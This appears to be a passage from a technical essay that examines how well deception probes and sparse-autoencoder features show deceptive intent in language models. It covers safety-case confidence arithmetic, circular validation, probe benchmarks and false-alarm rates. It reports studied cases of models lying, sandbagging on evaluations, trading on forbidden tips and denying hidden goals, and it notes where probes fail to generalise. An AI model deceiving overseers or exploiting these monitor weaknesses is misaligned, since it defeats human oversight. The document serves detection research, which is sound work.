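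*Clear, Compelling Arguments* includes a GSN chart with branches for deceptive alignment and weapons-related capabilities. Each branch has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The chart shows where evidence would go, but a reader still has to judge how much support each piece gives.

### How much confidence survives four links

Suppose the engineer gives each of the first four links (measurement, identity, causal role and attribution) a 90% chance of holding in this session. If the links are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

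0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

If the four links aren't independent, the chance that all of them hold is lowest when no two ever fail together. Each link then removes its own 10%, leaving 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. The chance is highest, at 0.9, when all four fail on the same occasions. Adding deployment as a fifth link at 0.9 lowers the figure for independent links to 0.59 and the minimum to 0.5.

These figures are the chances that every step of the argument is right. The conclusion could be true even if a step is wrong, so its probability is at least 0.66, provided that the steps entail it. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the engineer would need nearly 99% confidence in each of the four links. Barrett and colleagues found the same effect in part of a safety case about cyber misuse. It had only seven components, but 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% in each.

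Multiplying is wrong for some arguments, however. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how much the result depends on the way the subclaims fit together. They take three subclaims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims support the main claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
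| All are necessary and independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | average of the three | 0.85 |
| Each removes doubts that another already covers | the largest of the three | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the chances that the second and third subclaims hold given that the earlier ones do. A chain from a reading to intent belongs in this row. If the engineer's figures of 0.9 were already conditional in this way, their product of 0.66 would be exact even without assuming independence.

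A developer could easily use the last row by mistake, treating three pieces of evidence as independent reasons to believe that the model intends to deceive: a probe that separates lies from truths, an automatic label that reads "deception", and a steering experiment that changes the model's answers. The probe result supports measurement, the label supports identity and the experiment supports causal role, so each addresses a different link. All three links have to hold, and so does attribution, which none of the evidence supports.

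### Why good links can make a bad chain

A chain of inferences can be weak even when every link is strong, because probabilistic support is not transitive. A fact can support one claim, and that claim can support another, without the fact supporting the second claim. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a pack of cards. Learning that a card is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, and the ace of hearts is certainly red. But half of all aces are red, as in the full pack, so learning that the card is an ace is no evidence that it is red.

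Something worse can happen with a probe. Suppose a company's records include 1,000 sessions in which the agent represents deception. In 900 of these the agent is deceiving someone, and in the other 100 it is reading about another person's deception. The probe fires in 100 sessions, and the agent represents deception in 90 of them. Both rates are 90%, and multiplying them gives an estimate of 81% for the chance that the agent is deceiving someone when the probe fires.

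But suppose the company trained the probe on texts that discuss lying openly. All 90 correct alarms might then come from sessions in which the agent was reading about fraud, and the other 10 from sessions with no deception. The agent would be the deceiver in none of the sessions that raised an alarm. The second 90% figure was correct across all sessions involving deception, but wrong for the ones the probe flagged. The company needed to measure how often the agent is the deceiver when the probe fires, which it can't calculate from the two results it has.

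This doesn't contradict the floor of 0.6 for four links, because that floor applies to four statements about the same session. In the company's example, "if deception is present here, the agent is the deceiver" is almost always false for sessions where the alarm went off.

### A silent alarm

A probe's alarm and its silence can differ greatly as evidence, and a simple ratio measures how much each is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures of how well evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. One comes from codebreaking in the Second World War, and they attribute it to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It is the logarithm of

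P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false).

The ratio inside the logarithm is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of the claim. Suppose a probe misses 30% of cases of deceptive intent and gives false alarms in 1% of sessions without it. An alarm multiplies the odds of intent by 0.70 / 0.01 = 70. Silence multiplies them by 0.30 / 0.99, or about 0.3. If the engineer starts with a 5% probability that the agent means to deceive, an alarm raises it to about 79%, though that figure depends heavily on how common such intent is. After silence, the probability is

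(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6%. The engineer has some reason to worry less, but the starting figure of 5% still accounts for most of the reassurance.

If a second probe had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, both probes would miss only 9% of the cases, and the second probe's silence would lower the probability to about 0.5%. If it missed exactly the cases that the first one misses, the probability would stay at 1.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby derive the general rule that new evidence adds most when it is unlikely given the earlier evidence alone but likely if the claim is also true. A second probe that makes the same mistakes as the first adds nothing, because its silence is already expected once the first is silent.

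Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a fifth of cases of deceptive intent take a form that no probe of this type can detect. Adding more such probes would then never bring the probability of deceptive intent below about 1%. Repeating the test has the same limitation. If the model evades the probe for a systematic reason, it will evade it in the same way each time, so five hundred sessions without a detection are much weaker evidence than they seem.

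Regulators want catastrophic failures in an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion hours of flight, a rate that would take about 115,000 years to confirm by testing alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failure, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n*. If their understanding of the design also makes them 95% confident that it contains no critical fault, the same test record supports a prediction about ten times as long. For an AI model, this prior confidence is usually what the safety case is meant to establish, so a developer can't assume it when interpreting a probe that has detected nothing.

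### The dispute about numbers

Graydon and Holloway doubted that anyone should use calculated confidence to decide whether a critical system may go into service. They examined twelve techniques for calculating it. Most inventors had shown only that their technique gave a plausible answer on their own example, and only two had tried any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway then looked for cases where the answers made no sense and found them for nine of the twelve, often by changing the inventors' examples. They also worried that the appearance of rigor would lead decision-makers to trust what other critics had called "superficially plausible nonsense".

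Graydon and Holloway examined an example in which a system is safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When they reduced confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety should have collapsed, but it fell only from about 90% to 86%. In another type of example, one of twenty subclaims is almost certainly false, but the overall score barely reflects this because the other nineteen are strong. They also showed that a developer could raise a score by dividing its arguments differently. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the developer splits the stronger one into ten parts, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%.

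In their 2025 reply, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that these techniques go wrong because they use a single number both to judge whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, people first judge soundness and deal with defeaters, so an argument with one hopeless subclaim never reaches the calculation. Their method also multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim. In the hazard example, this gives 89.9% when the list is almost certainly complete and 0.009% when it almost certainly isn't. They call the split subclaim example contrived, because a smaller piece of evidence would normally deserve less confidence than the whole.

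The reply deals with the counterexamples but relies heavily on human judgement. Someone has to decide that the argument is sound before calculating any number, and then choose the right row of the table. Graydon and Holloway had asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, but Bloomfield and Rushby offer reasoning and worked examples. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby described the first two calculations in the table, but in August 2025 they added a note that they no longer recommend them for general use.

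The inputs are also hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as an expert panel, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though they can still be wrong. In one part of their case, they claim that the developer would take a dangerous system offline within a week. Confidence in the claim's three steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these gives about 22%, while the most cautious calculation gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that 22% is the right figure here, since each step assumes that the one before it succeeded.

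Both camps accept that such numbers can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values mean little and that the calculations are useful mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points. When a decision needs a real probability, they advise putting it in the claim itself. An experiment can refute "the probe misses fewer than 5% of planted lies in coding sessions of this length" but not "we are 95% confident in the probe".

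### Four ways to assume the conclusion

All these calculations assume that the evidence for each link is independent of the conclusion. A chain is circular if checking a link relies on the conclusion that link is meant to support. A diagram may not show this, because every arrow can point upwards even if someone relied on the conclusion when producing the labels or choosing the test cases used as evidence.

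Circularity can enter through a probe's training labels. If a person or another model labelled texts as deceptive because the writers seemed to intend to mislead, the probe has learned to reproduce those judgements of intent. A high score on a new text then predicts how the labeller would classify it, so the developer can't use the score as independent confirmation that the labeller was right. The developer can test for this by rewriting the labelling rule without words for mental states. For the billing agent, the rule might be "the report contradicts the test log, and the log was in the agent's input". If nobody can apply the rule without first deciding what the agent intended, the labels presuppose the conclusion. If people can apply it without doing so, the developer can retrain the probe on the new labels and see whether its classifications change.

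The reasoning is also circular when researchers choose a feature and validate it on the same material. Suppose they have ten deceptive transcripts, ten honest ones, and a million features, each active on any given transcript with a probability of one half, by chance. Each feature then has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of being active on all the deceptive transcripts and none of the honest ones. So the researchers should expect to find about one perfect "deception feature" even if none of the million has anything to do with deception. Real features aren't coin flips, but searching a large set of them carries the same danger. One test is to shuffle the labels and repeat the entire search. If it finds equally good features for meaningless labels, the original result is not evidence that the feature tracks deception. The researchers should also fix the feature and the alarm threshold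 before they look at fresh transcripts, preferably ones that someone else collected.

A model may also interpret itself or a closely related model. If a copy of the billing agent describes the agent's activations, an error or bad motive in the agent may also affect the description. The weaker, trusted labeller in the 2024 sketch guards against dishonest descriptions, but even an honest interpreter may miss the same things as the agent if their training was similar. Researchers can test the interpreter on activations in which they have planted content that it could not guess from its other inputs. They can then repeat the work with an interpreter from a different developer. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and a behavioural experiment may show which.

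The last kind of circularity arises when a reading restates the text being written. Suppose the agent writes in its reasoning "I'll leave out the two failures", and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activation at that point as "planning to conceal failures". The description may only paraphrase the sentence, because the activation has to carry information about the words the model is reading and writing. If so, the engineer shouldn't count the two as separate evidence. To check, the engineer can have another model predict what the agent will do next, first from the transcript alone and then with the NLA's description added. If the description doesn't improve the predictions, it adds nothing to the transcript for predicting the agent's actions. A stricter test uses a reading taken before the agent has written anything about the failures.

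### When a circle is harmless

These tests remove particular circles, but some dependence will remain, because nobody has an independent record of what models intend. Researchers therefore have to judge their instruments partly by whether the readings fit what they already believe about the model. William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) discusses a related problem, which arises when we try to show that our senses are reliable by pointing to their good record, since we know that record only through our senses. Nobody could accept the premises of this argument without already trusting the senses, although it is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because the conclusion is not among the premises. Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the senses are in fact reliable, but someone who trusts a crystal ball could offer the same kind of argument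 for the ball.

Jonathan Vogel gave a simpler example in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver sees that the fuel gauge reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and then notes that the gauge was right. After many such successes, the driver decides that the gauge is reliable. The procedure is worthless because a broken gauge would have passed too. A developer does the same thing if it counts each of a probe's alarms as a correct detection with only the probe's reading as evidence.

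Scientists meet a harder version of this problem when they build an instrument to detect something nobody has observed before. The sociologist Harry Collins called it the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). His main case was Joseph Weber, a physicist who announced around 1970 that large metal bars had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists could not tell whether the bars worked without knowing whether waves that strong were reaching the Earth, and they could not know that without a working detector. Critics calibrated detectors with electrostatic pulses of known energy, but Weber objected that real waves might differ from the pulses. Collins concluded that logic and experiment alone had not ended the dispute, and that a social process had decided which experiments counted as competent.

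Allan Franklin disagreed in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994), arguing that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results. One was that Weber had reported matching signals between one of his bars and another group's detector, when the records he compared were about four hours apart because of a confusion over time zones. If a method finds matches between unrelated records, its matches are not good evidence of a real signal, and physicists could see this without first settling whether gravitational waves exist. Shuffling the labels in a search for deception features applies the same test. But Weber's objection about the pulses has a counterpart here too, since a probe that detects planted deception might miss deception that arises in some other way.

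Thermometry shows how people can calibrate an instrument without an independent standard. Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, describes the problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer measures temperature only if mercury expands in a known way as it gets hotter. To establish how it expands, one needs to know the true temperatures, which requires a thermometer. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had calibrated them, but disagreed in between.

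In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that accurate thermometers of the same type must at least agree with one another in the same conditions. Mercury thermometers failed this test because different kinds of glass expand differently, which made their readings diverge at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. This agreement was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove that they gave the true temperature.

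Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. People began with the feeling of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly agreed with it, and then used the instruments to correct the feeling. When they found that the temperature of boiling water varies with the vessel, they corrected their fixed points too, turning to steam as a steadier standard. The process was circular, since each stage relied on an earlier one that it later revised. It differed from the driver's circle because instruments could fail the checks, as mercury thermometers did, and because every starting assumption was open to correction.

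A developer can apply Regnault's test to probes by training several on different texts, with labels from different rules, and comparing their scores on new sessions. If the probes disagree widely, at most some of them measure deceptive intent. If they agree, they may still share a fault, such as a sensitivity to doubt, so agreement is necessary but not sufficient. The comparison with thermometry is limited because training a model against a probe can change what the probe detects, whereas water's boiling point doesn't adapt to the thermometer. Temperature is also a single quantity explained by physical theory, while "intent" in a language model might cover several different things.

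People came to trust thermometers over their own sense of touch partly because thermometers helped explain the mistakes people made by touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermometer gives one reading. A developer that wants a probe's result to override a careful reader's judgment of the transcript should likewise be able to explain what the reader missed, in a way that others can check without using the probe.

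## Controlled tests of what a probe reads

People who build a deception probe have to create their own fixed points by collecting replies they are willing to label honest or deceptive, whereas thermometer makers could use melting ice and boiling water. The measurement link, from the score to the label, depends on how good those examples are and how closely they resemble the replies the probe will later score.

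### Building a deception probe

The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). It was meant to detect when Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, was misleading someone for a purpose. The researchers presented short true and false factual statements as the model's own replies, each under two system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation). One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe had to predict from the activations which prompt the model had received.

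Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the recipe leaves out the end of each statement. A statement cut off after "The blue whale is the" could still turn out true or false, so the probe can't simply learn to recognise false statements.

Researchers usually train probes at several of a model's dozens of layers and keep the one that does best on a separate set of examples. The probe scores every token, so they average the scores over the whole reply. Averaging reduces the effect of odd scores on single tokens, but it can hide a short lie in a long reply. If the ten tokens of a lie each score 5 and the other 490 score 0, the average is only 0.1.

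The last choice is the threshold for an alarm. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), who rebuilt the Apollo probe at AISI for *Did you lie?*, set it so that 1% of the replies in Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, would raise an alarm. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of deception, but the 1% alarm rate holds only for traffic that resembles Alpaca.

### Apollo's results and a correction

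According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Apollo trained its probe on cases where researchers had instructed the model to deceive, then tested it in settings where the model would deceive spontaneously. In one setting, the model works as a trading agent and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo also tested the probe on role-playing scenarios.

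Natarajan and colleagues report that the Apollo probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies when its threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms. The probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and Apollo's researchers warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change the share of deception it caught.

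Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the reported performance only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's published code. The method was to average the scores within each Alpaca reply and then find the threshold that 1% of replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all replies and found the score that 1% of tokens exceed. When they corrected this, the detection rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. Since the corrected threshold catches less, it must be higher, which means the original flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

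The recipe also did worse on another model. Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model from Google, and its AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten sets of replies. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt openly tells the model to lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging, where Apollo's probe had done well. On one set from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict answers they give without pressure, it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing because honest replies usually scored higher than deceptive ones.

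In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe's score may rise when a reply goes against what the role calls for. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

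They then trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements. But they would have seen the same result if the probes mostly detected which instruction the model had received.

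### What the standard checks rule out

A probe can separate honest from deceptive examples for many reasons unrelated to deception. Researchers can run several checks, each of which rules out a different set of these reasons.

The oldest of these tests uses random labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), when researchers mostly used probes to study grammar. They worried that a flexible probe might learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The activations can't contain these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 97% of real parts of speech right and 92% of the random tags,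 its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorisation could account for much of its success.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the comparison is artificial. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible method is to memorise each word's tag.

A probe trained to detect deception can have high selectivity without measuring deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, is therefore too generous, at least for deception, in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question. Suppose the deceptive texts in a training set are longer than the honest ones. A probe that reads only length would still have high selectivity. It would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, because shuffling the labels also breaks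 their connection with length.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) used a control that can expose this problem. Several studies had measured evaluation awareness by how well a direction separates test questions from real user requests. Noël built directions that carried no information about evaluation, and they still reproduced a substantial part of each published score. The two groups of texts differed so much on the surface that many directions could separate them.

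A more direct check is to train a second classifier that sees only the text, usually as counts of words and short phrases. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic language and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which studied flattering and overly agreeable answers, a word-count classifier scored within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe on one model and 0.03 to 0.08 on another. When the gap is this small, the probe may be detecting little more than vocabulary.

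A large gap between a probe and a word-count baseline can also mislead. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested Gemma 3 models of four sizes on factual questions, with system prompts telling them either to be honest or to lie. Probes scored at least 0.998, while word counts performed close to chance. But in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions, so it may not have lied. On the two models where Kumar compared them, the probe separated these examples from honest replies as well as it separated successful lies. It may have detected an intention to lie that the model failed to carry out, or only the instruction to lie.

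Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using stricter data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses examples from the public collection Liars' Bench and counts a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

That study also tests each probe on kinds of lies that were absent from its training data. This check can show whether a probe has learned something general about lying. Kumar carried it out with three kinds of deception, and for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the AUROCs were:

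| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies about facts | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies about facts | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every probe was almost perfect on its own kind of deception, but most performed around chance or below on the others. At 0.15, a probe scores an honest reply higher than a deceptive one in 85% of pairs. The first probe would have looked flawless to a developer who tested it only on new questions of the kind used in training.

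Kumar also had the models answer in unusual styles, such as pirate talk or Shakespearean English. On these answers, the ordinary probe for the largest model performed at chance. Probes trained on four of the styles scored about 0.98 on four held-out styles. The activations therefore contained a usable signal, but the original training data had been too narrow for the probe to learn it.

The two inputs in a matched pair differ only in the concept being probed. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used this approach to examine probes for evaluation awareness. Test questions usually look like benchmarks, with numbered options, and real requests look like chat. A probe trained on this contrast classified 94.5% of real requests as tests when they were rewritten in benchmark format, and it classified none of the conversational test questions as tests. When Devbunova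 trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly classified all the conversational tests.

For deception, an ideal pair would be the same sentence said once as a lie and once as the truth. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with two model organisms that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though only one has it. A reader who sees only the transcripts can't tell which denial is false, but the paper's probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Wording can't explain this result, but other differences between the two models could have contributed, since they were trained differently.

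### Why certain labels are scarce

All these checks except random labels require knowing which replies are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence. Chughtai also co-wrote the Apollo study.

The three are interested in strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Simpler behaviour can look the same from outside. An opossum plays dead by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, it has probably learned a reflex and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, they would have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes with what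 the other party believes. A detector might work on reflexes and fail on strategy, or the reverse, so results from a test set that mixes the two are hard to interpret.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model's false statement is deceptive. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether a secure facility has had a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance that the benchmark counts as dishonest, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a part without trying to deceive anyone, like an actor who says false things on stage. The same doubt applies to Apollo's insider-trading test, because the prompt gives the model an elaborate role as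 a trading bot.

Researchers also tend to infer a model's belief from one conversation and assume it holds in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning, though it dropped other roles as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a probe would be correct not to flag it as a lie.

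Wrong labels can be common even in published data. Cooney and colleagues examined a part of Liars' Bench in which models appear to give wrong answers to dangerous science questions to avoid helping with harm. If the answer key is wrong, a reply labelled as a lie may be true. They asked another language model to check the key, and it disagreed with it in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

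One way around the problem is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with 163,016 transcripts. In most of them, the conversation establishes a fact that the model later contradicts, for example when a tool returns one result and the model reports another. This resembles the rule suggested earlier for the billing agent, that its report must contradict a test log it has read. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using a stronger language model as the standard. The labels don't cover misleading statements that are literally true. Smith and colleagues add that role-play and changing beliefs make falsehoods difficult to label too.

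Another workaround is to take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it will mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. But a probe tested this way may work only on deception that the model writes out, which a text monitor could catch anyway. Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a known belief, but they still have to check whether the belief took hold, which is itself a form of lie detection. Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents at work, whose actions can contradict what they say, though such cases have many possible explanations. They say that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones, but they don't claim that those detectors will fail.

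### Transfer to other tasks and models

The two largest tests of 2026 had rather different results. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and tested the probes on lies that the models were prompted to tell. The probes generally worked better on more capable models. The researchers then made 13 model organisms that hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and deny it when asked. They kept only the denials where the model's reasoning showed that it knew the denial was false.

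On these organisms, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest replies, but the threshold from Alpaca was in the wrong place. A probe that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?" did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen the lies by reading the same reasoning.

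Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors can't yet support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with 95% probability". They think detectors could more plausibly help as one of several tools in an audit.

Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained much better results with more varied training data and a more flexible probe that combines information from several layers and many tokens. Almost none of the training text came from the models they probed, and the falsehoods were mostly simple and artificial. The probes still transferred to agents carrying out hidden sabotage tasks, with an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of environments. Performance was still improving with more training data when they had used all they had.

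They also tested eight organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe had to separate denials of the organism's real goal from denials of goals it didn't have. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly on mathematics. A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each organism whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method's median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, so on these organisms the probe added little to the model's own output probabilities.

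One model organism promotes a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers. When the system prompt said the user had a free account, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this setting the model may not "believe" that it has the goal. A developer who tested only with free accounts would have found almost nothing and learned very little about how the model behaved with business customers.

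Some signals also carry over between models. *Rift* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to the activations from 48 neutral prompts, so that activations from different models can be compared. A probe trained on the Qwen model detected deception in two other small models that were not used in its training. But checks for the influence of prompt length gave mixed results, so part of what transferred may not be deception.

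Comparing scores across models is riskier still. Noël measured evaluation awareness in four Qwen models of different sizes, changing only the wording of the prompts that represented ordinary use. Measured awareness rose with model size under one wording (a correlation of 0.94) and fell under another (−0.82). Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and Noël reproduced both by changing the prompts. A lower score on a probe built from a single pair of prompts therefore doesn't show that a new model is less deceptive than the last one.

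All of these results come from models that nobody had trained to avoid the probe, and such training can spoil a probe.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Even a probe that transfers perfectly can produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a company's agents write a million reports, one in 10,000 of which is deceptive. The probe catches 95% of the deceptive reports and gives a false alarm on 1% of the honest ones. Then

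true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95,

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999,

share of alarms that are true = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

Fewer than one in a hundred alarms is correct. In the earlier example, where one session in twenty was deceptive, about 79% of alarms were correct, even though the probe had the same false-alarm rate and a lower detection rate. Catching every deceptive report here would raise the share of correct alarms only to 0.99%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 49%.

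As a first filter, such a probe would still cut the number of reports needing closer review from a million to about 10,000, which would take people about 840 hours at five minutes each. Adding a second monitor with the same error rates, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, would leave about 190 alarms, 47% of them true.

False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because a monitor may score every step of a session. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, 87% of honest 200-step sessions would contain at least one. In one set of environments with long sessions, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask the agent specifically about a "hidden side task" to keep false alarms down. They warn that false alarms may be a challenge in realistic use.

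Showing that a probe is good enough also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs to test the probe on about 30,000 honest replies from the intended setting and get no false alarms. Measuring the detection rate in real use is harder, because a random sample of 30,000 reports would contain only about three deceptive ones, and someone would have to identify them without relying on the probe.

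## Tests of whether a feature is what its label says

A developer could run all 30,000 of those replies, learn how often its alarm misfires, and still be wrong about what sets it off. A detector for doubt and a detector for deception may give the same results on every text in a test set but different results on a liar who has no doubts. The identity link requires that the label describe the feature correctly and still refer to the same feature in another context, after researchers retrain the autoencoder, or in the next version of the model.

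Easy test cases can make a label seem more accurate than it is. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines ten SAE features that each seemed to represent one name as the recipient in a sentence, like Mary in "John gave a drink to Mary". Each feature perfectly separated 50 prompts in which its name was the recipient from 200 other prompts (AUROC 1.00). But the other 200 prompts didn't contain the name, so a feature that responds to "Mary" anywhere in the text would have scored just as well. Prompts in which Mary gives the drink would distinguish the two kinds of feature. The paper presents the result as a best case.

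### Why training does not settle on one set of features

The classic SAE objective penalises reconstruction error and adds a penalty of λ per unit of feature activation. It does not require the features to be ones the model uses.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" have length one and are at right angles. To rebuild a blue square, the six-feature SAE needs both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The nine-feature SAE needs only its "blue square" feature, which points halfway between the two directions, at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both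 rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favours the nine combinations for their lower penalty, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

Many newer SAEs have no penalty term. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the *k* strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. Training still favors combined features, because using one "blue square" feature instead of separate "blue" and "square" features frees one of the *k* places for another feature.

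Different dictionaries can also be equally good. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, and trained SAEs on them from several random starting points. The SAEs found the other 80 features almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Different sets of directions can describe the same plane equally well, just as the grid on a town map can be drawn at different angles.

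### Training the autoencoder again

An SAE starts with random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so this threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a pair is unlikely to reach 0.7 by chance.

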